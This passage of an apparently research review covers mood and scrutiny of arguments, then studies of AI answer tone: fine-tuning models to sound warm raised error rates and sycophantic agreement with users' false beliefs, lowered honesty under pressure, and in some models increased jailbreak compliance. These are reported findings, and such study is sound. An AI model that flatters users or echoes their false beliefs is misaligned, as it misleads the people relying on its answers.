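The largest D came from the happy students who read the uplifting version without a forewarning. If they had formed their opinions by thinking the arguments through, those with more favourable thoughts should have approved more of the plan. This was true in most of the other groups, where the correlations were mostly between 0.3 and 0.8. In this group they were −0.02 for the strong arguments and 0.07 for the weak ones. Each of these two correlations is based on about 22 students, so the result may be chance, but it weakens the case that the group's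 large D reflected close scrutiny.

### Watching dull and funny film clips

Handley and Lassiter's other experiment did include a neutral group, but it measured attention to a film rather than scrutiny of arguments. After reading one of three mood-inducing articles, 124 men watched either a neutral or a funny clip from the comedy *Young Frankenstein*, lasting about two and a half minutes. In the neutral clip, three characters explore a dark library. In the funny one, a constable cheats at darts. Participants pressed a button whenever they thought one meaningful event had ended and another had begun. Earlier research had found that people who mark more events also tend to remember more of what they saw.

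| Mood | Events marked, neutral clip | Events marked, funny clip |
|---|---|---|
| Sad | 8.3 | 15.8 |
| Neutral | 14.7 | 15.1 |
| Happy | 10.4 | 16.5 |

Men in a neutral mood marked about the same number of events in both clips. Happy and sad men marked fewer in the neutral clip, apparently because it offered them little enjoyment. But the overall interaction between mood and clip was not significant (p = 0.10), and neither were the individual differences in how much the men later remembered. Handley and Lassiter accept that they cannot rule out that happy men may instead have organised the neutral clip into fewer, larger events without missing anything.

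Happy men did not mark clearly more events in the funny clip than men in a neutral mood did. The experiment therefore supports the idea that happy people attend less to material they do not enjoy, but not that they attend more to material they do enjoy. The evidence for scrutiny above the ordinary level comes mainly from the first of the 1995 experiments.

Hedonic contingency also does not explain why a question about the weather restored happy students' scrutiny, or why red paper and smiling listeners seemed to reduce scrutiny without making anyone happier. The wish to stay happy may add to the effect of a safe-environment signal, but it is unlikely to replace that signal as an explanation.

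### A good mood as a resource for facing bad news

Trope and Pomerantz found in 1998 that people in a good mood were relatively more interested in negative feedback about themselves. In the same year, Lisa Aspinwall proposed that happy people neglect negative information unless it is useful for another goal.

Raghunathan and Trope extended this idea in 2002, proposing that a good mood is a resource. Learning about a personal weakness or a health risk feels bad in the short term but can help people later, and someone in a good mood can better tolerate the unpleasantness. In one study, people read about caffeine's harmful effects. A good mood made the message more persuasive only for people who consumed caffeine, to whom it was relevant.

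According to the mood maintenance account, happy people have more to lose by thinking about bad news, whereas according to the resource account, they can bear the loss more easily. Both can be right, depending on how useful the news is. If it has no bearing on a person's life, she gains nothing by letting it worsen her mood, so she may as well ignore it. If it concerns her own health, the benefit of thinking about it may outweigh the harm to her mood, especially when she feels good enough to cope with it.

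People can be more persuaded without having scrutinised the arguments more closely. Dutch researchers later addressed this with an experiment on repetitive strain injury (RSI). They gave 121 students an invented personality test and told them that their risk of RSI was either quite high or quite low. The students read about the consequences of RSI, recalled three good or three bad events from their lives, and then read strong or weak arguments for training that could prevent the injury. One strong argument was that, according to research, people who knew how to prevent RSI were in better health. One weak argument was that the institute would not sell the training if it did not work.

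Argument quality significantly affected attitudes in only one of the four mood and risk groups, the happy students who believed they were at high risk. The thoughts students listed followed the same pattern. The interaction between risk, mood and argument quality was significant for both measures, though not by a wide margin (p < 0.05). A good mood therefore seems to have increased scrutiny of a threatening message when students thought it concerned them.

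This is difficult to explain if happy people scrutinise only pleasant messages, and equally difficult if a bad mood makes people careful by signalling that something is wrong. Students who felt bad and had just learned that they were at risk had good reason to look closely at the advice, yet they did not distinguish between strong and weak arguments. The researchers suggest that these students lacked the resources to deal with a threat.

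The experiment had several limitations. Each combination of mood, risk and argument strength contained only about 15 students. The good and bad moods differed by only about 0.4 standard deviations. Even students in the high-risk group rated their vulnerability below the midpoint, at 3.65 on a seven-point scale. The experiment also had no neutral mood group, so it is unclear whether good moods raised scrutiny or bad moods lowered it.

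In a second experiment, 32 smokers read about the dangers of smoking and then decided as quickly as they could whether strings of letters were real words. Those in a good mood recognised threatening words such as "lung cancer" (one word in Dutch) in 540 milliseconds on average, against 613 for those in a bad mood. For neutral words, the averages were 592 and 594. The good mood seems to have drawn the smokers' attention to the threat or made them less inclined to avoid it. However, recognising threatening words faster does not show that they would examine an argument more closely.

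The resource account applies more naturally to a person who asks an AI assistant about her own symptoms than to a paid evaluator who compares answers to other people's questions, because the person with symptoms has a personal reason to find out whether the answer is right. The evaluator may have a professional reason to judge the answers well, but she usually has no personal stake in their content.

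### Certainty as an alternative to pleasantness

Other researchers doubt that the pleasantness of a feeling determines how much people think. Emotions also differ in how certain people feel about what is happening and what will happen next. An angry person usually feels sure who is to blame, while a frightened one does not know how things will turn out. In 2001, Larissa Tiedens and Susan Linton argued that people carry this certainty over to whatever they do next. In their view, someone who already feels sure sees little need to examine a message closely, while someone unsure keeps looking for information.

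Tiedens and Linton varied both certainty and pleasantness to separate their effects. Their pleasant states included contentment and surprise, which differ in certainty, and their unpleasant ones included anger, disgust, worry and fear. They also compared certain and uncertain forms of sadness. Across several studies, people relied more on simple cues after emotions that involved certainty than after those that involved uncertainty. On this account, happy people in the early experiments were less careful because their happiness came with a feeling of certainty. However, only one of the studies included a neutral group, so the others don't show whether certainty reduced scrutiny, uncertainty increased it, or both.

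Anger is a useful test of the certainty account because angry people feel both bad and certain. Under that account, they should be less careful than sad people. In research on stereotypes by Bodenhausen, Sheppard and Kramer, angry people did rely more on simple rules of thumb. But in the fluoride experiment by Bohner and colleagues, argument quality influenced angry people more than sad ones. Certainty can explain both results only if anger has different effects on how people take in arguments and how they form an impression of a person.

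How people interpret an unpleasant feeling also seems to matter. According to Handley and Lassiter, sad people in a 2001 experiment by Gerd Bohner and Thomas Weinerth put little effort into thinking about a message after the experimenters had drawn their attention to a possible cause of their sadness. This fits feelings-as-information theory, although sad students in the weather experiment kept scrutinising the arguments after a similar reminder.

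### Six pleasant feelings with different effects

Griskevicius, Shiota and Neufeld (2010) asked in *Influence of Different Positive Emotions on Persuasion Processing* whether all pleasant feelings reduce scrutiny. They started from the idea that different positive emotions evolved to help people use different opportunities. Amusement, for instance, accompanies play, in which people can practise skills without serious consequences, so an amused person has little reason to be careful. Awe arises when people meet something that doesn't fit their understanding of the world, and it should make them take in new information. Caring for a child or an animal requires alertness to danger.

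In their first experiment, 398 students wrote about a personal experience chosen to produce one of six positive emotions, or about the last time they did their laundry. They then read nine strong or nine weak arguments for comprehensive exams. In a pretest, other students had rated how happy each writing task made them, from 0 to 6. The last column of the table compares approval after weak arguments with approval in the laundry group.

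| Emotion | Topic of the writing task | Happiness | Approval after weak arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Doing the laundry | 2.12 | – |
| Amusement | Something funny | 4.20 | Higher (p = 0.018) |
| Anticipatory enthusiasm | Looking forward to something good | 5.50 | Higher (p = 0.055) |
| Attachment love | Being looked after by someone | 3.26 | Higher (p = 0.062) |
| Contentment | Feeling full after a delicious meal | 5.00 | Not clearly different (p = 0.23) |
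| Awe | Seeing a panoramic view for the first time | 5.11 | Lower (p = 0.034) |
| Nurturant love | Looking after a person or an animal | 3.36 | Lower (p = 0.032) |

Students who felt awe or nurturant love distinguished more sharply between strong and weak arguments. They were not simply harder to please, because that would have lowered their approval of both versions, and the emotions made no difference to how persuasive the strong arguments were. Judging by the reported tests, D was about 0.6 standard deviations in the neutral group, 1.3 among students who wrote about awe and 1.1 among those who wrote about nurturant love. It was roughly 0.3 or less for each of the other four emotions.

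Awe made people almost as happy as anticipatory enthusiasm did, but the two had opposite effects, so the amount of happiness cannot explain the results. Sadness also cannot explain why nurturant love made students more careful. The writing task for nurturant love produced some sadness (1.84 on the same scale from 0 to 6), but the task for attachment love produced about as much (1.93) and made weak arguments more persuasive.

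The individual comparisons are less certain than the overall pattern. Three of the six differences from the neutral group were significant, all with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. The two more careful groups differed from the neutral group in D by an estimated 0.7 and 0.5 standard deviations, with standard errors of nearly 0.4. The interaction between emotion and argument strength across all seven groups was significant (p ≈ 0.01). This is better evidence that positive emotions differ from one another than that any one of them differs from a neutral mood.

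Griskevicius and colleagues repeated the test for four of the emotions with 337 other students, who read short stories instead of writing. They then read an essay in favour of stricter grading, which contained only weak arguments but came from a Harvard professor. Amusement and anticipatory enthusiasm again led to more agreement than the neutral story, while awe and nurturant love led to less. Each difference was about half a point on a nine-point scale, and the one for amusement was only marginally significant.

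Everyone in this second experiment read the same weak essay, so the results could reflect either a change in scrutiny or a general change in agreement. The thoughts that students listed do not show which occurred. Those who felt awe listed more thoughts than the neutral group (7.2 against 5.1), but the number of thoughts did not predict their attitudes. Those who felt nurturant love listed no more than the neutral group. Griskevicius and colleagues accept that nurturant love may have changed what students thought about stricter grading without making them think harder.

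The experiment also tested the certainty account by asking students how certain the situation in their story seemed. On a nine-point scale, the neutral story averaged 6.3, awe 5.8 and nurturant love 5.4. Awe and nurturant love also went with less agreement, as the account predicts. But the amusing story increased agreement even though it had the lowest certainty, at 5.35. No other single factor that Griskevicius and colleagues measured could explain the results for all four emotions. For anticipatory enthusiasm, they found some evidence that students agreed more because they had more favourable thoughts relative to unfavourable ones.

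Most researchers who study happy moods induce them with funny films, small gifts or memories of happy events. As Griskevicius and colleagues point out, these methods probably produce amusement, enthusiasm and attachment love, the feelings that made weak arguments more persuasive. The early results may therefore hold for the moods that researchers induced but not for every pleasant feeling.

A joke in a warm AI answer may amuse the reader, and reassurance may make her feel looked after. The second feeling is attachment love, which Griskevicius and colleagues defined for participants in the pretest as wanting to stay close to people who care for you and let them handle everything. Both feelings would tend to make her less careful, though the evidence for attachment love comes from a single comparison that fell just short of significance. An answer that introduced a new and astonishing subject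 might produce something closer to awe.

### A good mood as an endorsement of current thinking

Jeffrey Huntsinger, Linda Isbell and Gerald Clore proposed in 2014 that a good mood has no fixed effect on how people think. In their view, people take it as a sign to keep thinking the way they already are. Someone relying on a first impression will therefore trust it, while someone checking each step of an argument will carry on checking. This account keeps the central idea of feelings-as-information theory, which Clore had helped to found, that people treat feelings as evidence. But it holds that people treat them as evidence of the value of their own thoughts, rather than of the safety of the situation.

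Some of the results already described fit this well. In the second experiment by Bless, Mackie and Schwarz, happy people distinguished between strong and weak arguments after rating them but not after counting them, as if they went along with whatever the earlier task had brought to mind. In the RSI experiment, students learned about their risk before they recalled the good or bad events. If the news had put them in a critical frame of mind, a good mood would have encouraged it and a bad mood discouraged it, as the results suggest.

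The student-fee experiment is harder to reconcile with the account. Instructing participants to evaluate the arguments should have put them in an evaluative way of thinking, and happy participants should then have scrutinised the message more than sad ones. The instruction did help happy participants scrutinise the message, but argument quality still affected their recommended fees less than it affected those of sad participants. This difference may be due to chance.

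The endorsement account is also difficult to refute unless researchers establish beforehand how people are thinking. Otherwise they can attribute a small D among happy people to reliance on impressions and a large D to analysis. A proper test would have some people practise analysing arguments and others practise judging by first impressions, then change their moods and measure D for both groups. The account implies that a pleasant mood could make habitually careful evaluators more careful and habitually hasty ones hastier.

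The table sets out how closely a happy reader should scrutinise a message on each account, compared with a reader in a neutral mood.

| Account | Pleasant message | Unpleasant message |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-environment signal | Less closely, unless she expects that thinking about it will keep her happy | Less closely, unless another goal requires effort |
| Capacity | Less closely, especially if time is short | Less closely, especially if time is short |
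| Hedonic contingency | As closely or more closely | Less closely, unless the message serves another goal |
| Mood as a resource | No specific prediction | More closely if it is useful to her; otherwise no more closely |
| Certainty | Less closely if her happiness comes with certainty; more closely if it comes with uncertainty | The same as for a pleasant message |
| Distinct positive emotions | Less closely if she feels amusement, enthusiasm or attachment love; more closely if she feels awe or nurturant love | No separate prediction |
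| Endorsement of current thinking | More closely if she is already analysing; less closely if she is relying on impressions | The same as for a pleasant message |

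## Pooled results, sample sizes and replications

All of these accounts explain the finding that happy people distinguish less between strong and weak arguments than other people do. Whether that finding needs explaining depends on how precisely the early experiments measured the effect and whether later experiments replicated it.

### How precise the first estimate was

The first student-fee experiment gave a mood interaction of 2.5 points on a nine-point scale, with about ten women in each group. To see how far chance could have moved that figure, suppose that individual ratings within a group had a standard deviation, s, of 2 points. This is an assumption, not a value from the experiment. The standard error of the interaction is then

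2s/√n = (2 × 2)/√10 ≈ 1.3 points

The observed interaction is about two standard errors from zero, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0 to 5 points. The true effect of mood on scrutiny might be anywhere from zero to twice the observed effect.

Two checks on the assumption point in opposite directions. *Negative Affect as a Danger Signal* (Hughes, 2006), a dissertation modelled on the student-fee experiment, reported a standard deviation of 1.70 for attitudes on a seven-point scale, equivalent to about 2.3 on a nine-point scale. In the fee experiment itself, however, a shift of only 1.3 points from the baseline group was significant. If the baseline group was about as large as the others, this would require a standard deviation of about 1.5 or less.

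| Assumed standard deviation | Standard error of the interaction | 95% confidence interval around 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 to 4.4 |
| 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 to 5.0 |
| 2.3 | 1.5 | −0.4 to 5.4 |

Even the most favourable assumption leaves room for a true interaction of well under one point.

Small experiments also tend to exaggerate effects if researchers mainly publish significant results. Suppose the true interaction were 1.25 points, half the observed one, and the standard deviation were 2. With ten people per group, an estimate would have to be at least 2.5 points, twice the true value, to count as significant. Only about one in six such experiments would produce an estimate that large.

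To have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 2.5 points, an experimenter would need about 20 people in each of the four groups. Detecting an interaction of 1.25 points would take about 80 per group, or 320 in all, because halving the effect quadruples the required sample. The early experiments were much smaller. The two fee experiments had eight groups each, with 87 and 75 participants in total. A field experiment in *Affect and persuasion* that compared good and neutral moods had 78.

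Schwarz and colleagues included two nonsignificant interactions from this period in their review, one in the telephone-booth study and one for the size of donations in the wheelchair-ramp study. This makes it less likely that the researchers reported only their successes, though the published record doesn't show how many experiments were never reported.

### What pooling the experiments adds

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments, usually giving more weight to the larger ones, so its estimate can be far more precise than that of any single experiment. Hullett published one on mood and persuasion in 2005. Gasper and Spencer cite it in support of the hedonic contingency hypothesis and of the conclusion that argument strength influences happy people less than people in a neutral or bad mood.

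The two conclusions are compatible, because an average across experiments depends on which messages the experimenters chose. In an invented example, the happy group's D is 2 points smaller than the comparison group's for unpleasant messages and 0.5 points larger for pleasant ones. If nine experiments in ten use unpleasant messages, the pooled interaction is

0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.75 points

With equal numbers of both kinds, it would be only 0.75 points. Most of the early experiments used messages that argued for higher fees or extra exams. People who evaluate AI answers read a different mixture, much of it helpful replies to questions somebody wanted to ask, so even a very precise average from this literature would not apply directly to them.

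The conditions under which happy people scrutinise more are also less settled than the second conclusion suggests. Gasper and Spencer list later work, up to 2015, in which good moods increased scrutiny of rewarding messages, such as those with positive content or a likeable source. Ziegler and Diehl report the opposite for sources.

Two experiments described earlier show how much a larger study can change an average. The fee experiment found an effect of 2.5 points, with a standard error of about 1.3 on the assumption above. Handley and Lassiter's larger experiment found an effect of 0.2 points for the depressing tuition message, with a standard error of about 0.5. When the two are weighted by precision, the larger experiment counts about six times as much, and the average is 0.5 points with a standard error of about 0.5. This is only an illustration, because the two experiments presented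 their messages differently. But anyone who expects an effect of two or three points in a new setting is relying on the smaller experiment.

Averaging also cannot correct for unpublished results. If experiments with large interactions were easier to publish, a meta-analysis of published experiments will overestimate the effect, and its narrow confidence interval will make the overestimate look reliable.

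### Three later tests

In *Mood State, Issue Involvement, and Argument Strength on Responses to Persuasive Appeals*, Moore, Sinclair and Lovsin (2007) repeated the basic comparison with 144 psychology students. They randomly assigned the students to a happy or sad mood, strong or weak arguments, and high or low involvement (how much the issue mattered to them personally).

As in the original study, sad students were persuaded only by strong arguments, while happy students were persuaded equally by strong and weak ones. With 36 students for each combination of mood and argument strength, this test was considerably more precise than the original. If ratings again had a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of the mood interaction was about 0.7 points. The test was not fully independent, because Robert Sinclair had also led the 1994 weather experiment, which found the same pattern.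 It also had no neutral group, so sadness may again have produced part of the difference.

Involvement had no effect on attitudes. This is hard to reconcile with the view that mood changes how much people think only when nothing else has already determined it. On that view, students with a personal stake should have examined the arguments whatever their mood, so the difference between happy and sad students should have shrunk. The result also fits poorly with the later version of the safe-environment explanation, in which happy people make an effort as soon as another goal requires it.

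But the experiment could easily have missed such a change. Involvement divides each group in two, leaving 18 students in each half, and the test must compare one interaction with another. On the same assumption, the standard error of that difference is about 1.3 points, so even a change of 2 points might not have been detected.

The pattern in the students' listed thoughts was more complicated than the pattern in their attitudes. Happy students' thoughts showed modest signs of scrutiny. Sad students' thoughts showed clear signs of scrutiny when involvement was high, but tended to match their mood when it was low. A bad mood alone therefore did not seem to guarantee careful thinking, even though the sad students' attitudes suggested that it had. Moore and colleagues suggest that involvement may alter mood's effect on scrutiny without altering its effect on the attitudes they measured.

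Hughes repeated the 1990 experiment, aiming for stronger control over how the bad mood arose, and her results did not follow the expected pattern. She had 183 students at Michigan State University, about 30 in each of six groups. The message argued that everyone should have to take a statistics course, a requirement the university was then considering. One group read 50 depressing statements on a computer screen before the message. Another read 50 neutral statements while unpleasant pictures and words, such as a wrecked car with the word "death", flashed at the edge of the screen for 90 milliseconds. A third group read only the neutral statements.

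Students in the neutral group rated the strong message as stronger than the weak one. Students in the two groups meant to feel bad did not, although theories that link bad moods with careful thinking predict that they would distinguish the messages better. In the 1990 experiment, mood had no detectable effect on such ratings.

The mood check makes this hard to interpret. On a scale from −4 to 4, the neutral group averaged 1.54 and the group that saw the hidden pictures 1.69, so the pictures had not lowered mood. A bad mood is probably not why that group didn't rate the two messages differently, and the result may have been chance. The depressing statements lowered mood, but only to 0.72, which is still on the pleasant side. Hughes had no happy group either, so her dissertation doesn't test the claim about happy people. But it weakens the assumption that a mildly bad mood reliably makes people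 more discerning, which matters because several of the early comparisons depend on how sad participants behaved.

*A test of competing hypotheses of the effects of mood on persuasion* (Banas, Turner and Shulman, 2012) is the most elaborate of the later tests. It combined two moods (happy or sad), three levels of argument strength, high or low involvement, and a topic that participants already favoured or opposed, for a total of 24 conditions. It tested three competing explanations: lack of motivation in a good mood, hedonic contingency, and mood as a resource for facing bad news.

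Argument strength again affected sad participants more than happy ones, which favours the lack-of-motivation hypothesis. Because the experiment included moderate arguments, this result does not depend entirely on a contrast between very good and very bad ones. Argument strength also mattered more when participants favoured the position than when they opposed it.

That last result would support hedonic contingency only if the topic affected happy participants' scrutiny more than sad participants'. If everybody examines welcome proposals more closely, mood doesn't explain the result, and Handley and Lassiter's data have the same problem. A general loss of discrimination in a good mood doesn't obviously support the resource hypothesis, which predicts that happy participants will discriminate better than sad ones on unwelcome topics that concern them personally.

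Banas and colleagues also found that argument quality predicted persuasion better than anything else they varied, although mood changed how much it mattered. The early experiments can give a different impression, because in several of them D in the happy group was close to zero.

### What a decisive replication would need

Moore et al. and Banas et al. found the interaction again, but Handley and Lassiter, with 346 students, and Ziegler and Diehl, with 137, found none on average. Differences in the messages, the speakers or the time available may explain the conflict, but researchers proposed most of these explanations after seeing their results.

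Preregistration guards against this problem by having researchers publicly commit to a prediction, a sample size and a statistical test before they collect any data. None of the tests of mood and argument quality described so far was a preregistered replication or involved many laboratories working to a common plan. Yap and colleagues' 2017 attempts to repeat the weather findings concerned life satisfaction, not the scrutiny of arguments.

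Fixing the statistical test in advance would matter as much as a larger sample, given the tailored tests used by Soldat and by Handley and Lassiter. In a good replication, the planned test would be the direct comparison of D between happy, neutral and sad groups. To have a good chance of detecting an effect half the size of the 1990 one, the study would need 480 participants, with 80 reading strong arguments and 80 reading weak arguments in each mood.

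### The case that good moods make people credulous

Some psychologists consider the broader point well established. In the 2025 review *On The Role of Affect in Interpersonal Trust*, Forgas argues that a good mood signals safety and makes people more trusting and less able to detect misleading information, while a mildly bad mood works as an alarm. He concludes that the evidence supports the intuition of salespeople and politicians that cheerful audiences are easier to mislead.

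Forgas draws mainly on experiments that he and his co-authors ran. Their wide range of tasks is a strength, but agreement among them is weaker support than agreement among independent laboratories would be. The experiments use lies, rumours and meaningless sentences rather than strong and weak arguments for the same conclusion, so they provide no values of D.

In the experiment closest to the present question, Forgas, Matovic and Slater asked about 80 people to rate how meaningful they found randomly generated sentences, some in New Age language ("Good health imparts reality to subtle creativity") and some in psychological jargon. People in a good mood found the sentences more meaningful than people in a neutral or bad mood did. They also read faster and later remembered fewer details. People who found the sentences more meaningful were slightly more confident in their judgments (r = 0.23),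 so confidence did not indicate accuracy.

Since all the sentences were nonsense, higher ratings could reflect a general rise in approval. Persuasion experiments that use only a weak message have the same problem. Forgas adds a signal-detection analysis, which separates how well people distinguish between two kinds of material from how readily they accept both. In this analysis, happy people were worse than people in a bad mood at distinguishing correct from misleading information. The comparison does not show how either group differs from people in an ordinary mood.

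In Forgas's other experiments, bad mood often accounted for the difference between groups. Forgas and East showed people films to change their mood, then videos of men and women who denied a theft, half of them truthfully. The speakers had been promised free cinema tickets if viewers believed them. Only viewers in a bad mood detected the lies better than chance, while happy and neutral viewers performed at chance. In another study, students watched a staged incident in a lecture hall and, a week later, answered questions containing false details, such as a brown coat that the intruder had not worn. Students in a bad mood adopted almost none of these details, fewer than students in a neutral or good mood.

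Forgas presents these results as evidence about both moods, but they are stronger evidence that a bad mood can make people sceptical than that a good mood makes them more gullible than usual. The nonsense experiment is the relevant one for an evaluator who starts in an ordinary mood and becomes more cheerful, but it does not show whether she would still prefer a sound argument to an unsound one.

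## How warm tone affects the accuracy of AI answers and the votes they receive

An evaluator who reads warm answers less carefully does more harm if those answers also contain more errors. Researchers have measured how many mistakes language models make after being trained to sound warm. The operators of a public voting site have analysed whether people vote for cheerful answers, but neither group measured how closely people read the answers.

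### Five models trained to sound warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, fine-tuned five language models, training them further on a small set of examples. The models were GPT-4o, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 (32 billion parameters), and two versions of Llama 3.1 (8 billion and 70 billion parameters).

The training examples came from 1,617 real conversations between users and ChatGPT. Ibrahim and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each of the 3,667 answers to sound warmer, with more empathy, informal wording and validating language, while keeping the meaning and facts the same. They measured warmth with a score that compares how likely a text is to follow phrases such as "My friend said" with how likely it is to follow phrases such as "The stranger said". The score rose steeply during the first two passes through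 the examples and then levelled off, so they compared each original model with its version after two passes. Human raters also found the trained versions warmer.

Both versions then answered 125 prompts about disinformation and 500 questions from each of three tests, which covered general knowledge, common misconceptions and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. The warm versions' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on general knowledge.

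In further tests, the researchers added a sentence about the user's feelings, the user's relationship with the assistant, or what was at stake. They also added false beliefs, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| What was at stake | 7.4 |
| Relationship with the assistant | 6.6 |
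| – of which admiration or deference | 5.2 |
| Feelings | 8.9 |
| – of which sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and feelings | 12.1 |

These averages come from several regressions, so small differences between the rows mean little. Sadness clearly increased the gap between warm and original models, while anger, happiness and closeness did not change it significantly.

Ibrahim and colleagues report in their abstract that errors rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. Most averages in the table are below that range and none is near the top, so the larger figures presumably come from particular combinations of model, task and context. For an ordinary question, 7 points is the better estimate. That is still a large change because the original models made few errors on some tasks, and the relative increase averaged 60% across tasks.

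When users stated a false belief, warm models' error rate was 11 points higher, but only part of that gap is due to sycophancy. The gap was already about 7 points when users stated no belief, so warm models' greater tendency to agree with a false belief accounts for roughly 4 points. They would probably have made the other errors anyway.

All these figures count the models' errors. They don't show whether readers would notice the errors, or whether warm wording would make them notice fewer. The models also date from 2024, and developers have since released several newer generations.

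### Whether warmth caused the errors

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the style of the examples, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether something other than warmth explained the extra errors. The warm and original models refused harmful requests about equally often and scored about the same on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest Llama model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models' answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, but adjusting for length reduced the extra errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

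The most informative check was to train three of the models on the same conversations with the answers rewritten to be cold (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above to 13 points below those of the original models, and were consistently lower than the warm models' rates. This suggests that the conversations themselves did not cause the warm models' errors.

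Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this conclusion in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They used three models of about 8 billion parameters and a larger set of 15,870 ChatGPT conversations. They trained one version of each model on the original answers and another on warm rewrites. The table shows the average change in accuracy across the three models, in percentage points, on the factual tests that both research groups used.

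| Test | Trained on original answers | Trained on warm rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −7.0 | −5.7 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | −7.0 | −6.7 |
| Medicine (MedQA) | −5.0 | −5.3 |

Accuracy fell about as much without the warm rewriting as with it. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the mismatch between long conversations in training and short factual questions in the tests.

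The two results are compatible because the comparison groups differed. Cold answers are concise and direct, which may itself protect accuracy, so comparing warm models with cold ones shows that warm training is worse than cold training, but not that it is worse than neutral training. The original ChatGPT answers are closer to a neutral comparison, but Shi and colleagues used them only with small models, whereas the cold models whose size is public had at least 32 billion parameters. Training those larger models on the original answers would help determine whether warm training is worse than neutral training.

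Prompting a model to be warm involves no further training, so training data cannot explain any resulting loss of accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues told three original models to be warm and found smaller and less consistent losses than after fine-tuning, though accuracy fell by up to 14 points when users stated false beliefs. In tests by Shi and colleagues, a similar instruction lowered GPT-4o mini's score on general knowledge from 73% to 62%, but raised a small Llama model's score in mathematics from 39% to 65%, perhaps because a detailed prompt helped it to reason. A warm style can therefore reduce accuracy, but the effect depends on the model and the task.

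The effect of warm training on accuracy also depends on the training examples. When Shi and colleagues chose 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions, warm training changed accuracy on the three tests above by no more than 3 points. But it lowered honesty scores by 9 to 23 points in all three models. The researchers measured honesty by checking whether a model under pressure contradicts what it states without pressure.

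Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found something similar for safety. When they applied Ibrahim and colleagues' warm rewriting to four small models, two complied more often with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They then made the users in the training examples more disagreeable and had the assistant respond warmly while calming the situation. All four models trained on these examples resisted jailbreaks better than the originals and still scored as warmer. Ordinary warm examples may pair friendliness with giving people what they want, and a model can learn both.

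### Warmth and agreement in 2026 models

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight widely used models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both released in September 2026. Another language model played a user who sent five messages in each conversation, often pressing for agreement or praise. A third model scored the transcripts for sycophancy in 390 scenarios and, in another 110, for whether the assistant acknowledged the user's feelings and choices appropriately.

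With an ordinary prompt, the models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the scenarios, and all but one rarely failed to acknowledge the user's feelings. Telling them to put accuracy first made them much less sycophantic but colder. GPT-6 Astra's rate of sycophancy fell from 27% to 3%, while its rate of failing to acknowledge feelings rose from 1% to 16%. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate of sycophancy fell from 64% to 7%, while its rate of failing to acknowledge feelings rose from 6% to 42%.

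A third prompt asked for firm judgments with proportionate warmth. Pulipaka and colleagues tried it on four models, and it cut sycophancy by roughly half or more, to 8% for GPT-6 Astra and 25% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model still acknowledged the user in at least 108 of the 110 scenarios. The researchers had tuned this prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. The accuracy-first prompt still produced the least sycophancy in every model.

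A current model can sound warm without agreeing with everything, although the instructions that produced the most accurate answers tended to make it colder. Pulipaka and colleagues did not fine-tune any model to be warmer, and the other two follow-ups used small models. It is therefore unknown whether warmth training would make a model such as GPT-6 Astra lose as much accuracy as the five older models did.

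### Tone in Chatbot Arena votes

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and inaccuracy may go together partly because human raters reward warmth over correctness, which trains models to put warmth first too. Votes on Chatbot Arena provide some evidence about what raters reward. Visitors to the site ask two unnamed models a question and vote for the answer they prefer, and the site ranks the models by these votes.

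In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues analysed whether tone influences the votes in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. They had another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, label the assistant's tone in each conversation on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. "Positive" meant friendly, supportive and slightly cheerful, while "very positive" meant extremely enthusiastic. They also counted emojis.

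Their statistical model builds on the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates the strength of competitors from the results of paired contests. The probability that model i beats model j is

P(i beats j) = σ(θi − θj + β·(zi − zj))

Here θ is a model's strength and z describes the style of its answer, such as its length or tone. The coefficient β measures how much voters favour a feature of style, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. If two models are equally strong and write in the same style, each wins half the time. If β is positive for cheerfulness, the more cheerful of two equally strong models wins more than half the time.

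The first version, for length and formatting, appeared in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). It divides each difference in style between two answers by the sum of their values. The difference between 520 and 500 tokens (words or parts of words) is therefore only 0.02, while the difference between 40 and 20 is 0.33. LMSYS then put the features on a common scale to make their coefficients comparable.

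Chen and colleagues estimated the coefficients twice, once with length and formatting in the model and once without.

| Feature | With length and formatting | Tone and emojis only |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.238 | – |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 | 0.001 |
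| Number of emojis | −0.004 | −0.005 |

Voters favoured cheerful answers over neutral ones, but length mattered far more. If one unit on the common scale is a standard deviation, as is usual, a one-unit advantage in very positive tone would raise an AI model's chance of beating an equally good one from 50% to 50.7%, while the same advantage in length would raise it to 55.9%. The coefficients for positive tone are larger when the analysis leaves out length and formatting, which suggests that cheerful answers also tended to be longer or more heavily formatted. Emojis made almost no difference once the analysis accounted for tone.

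The effect looks larger without adjusting for which model wrote each answer. Very positive answers then beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time, but the models that wrote more positive answers may simply have been better.

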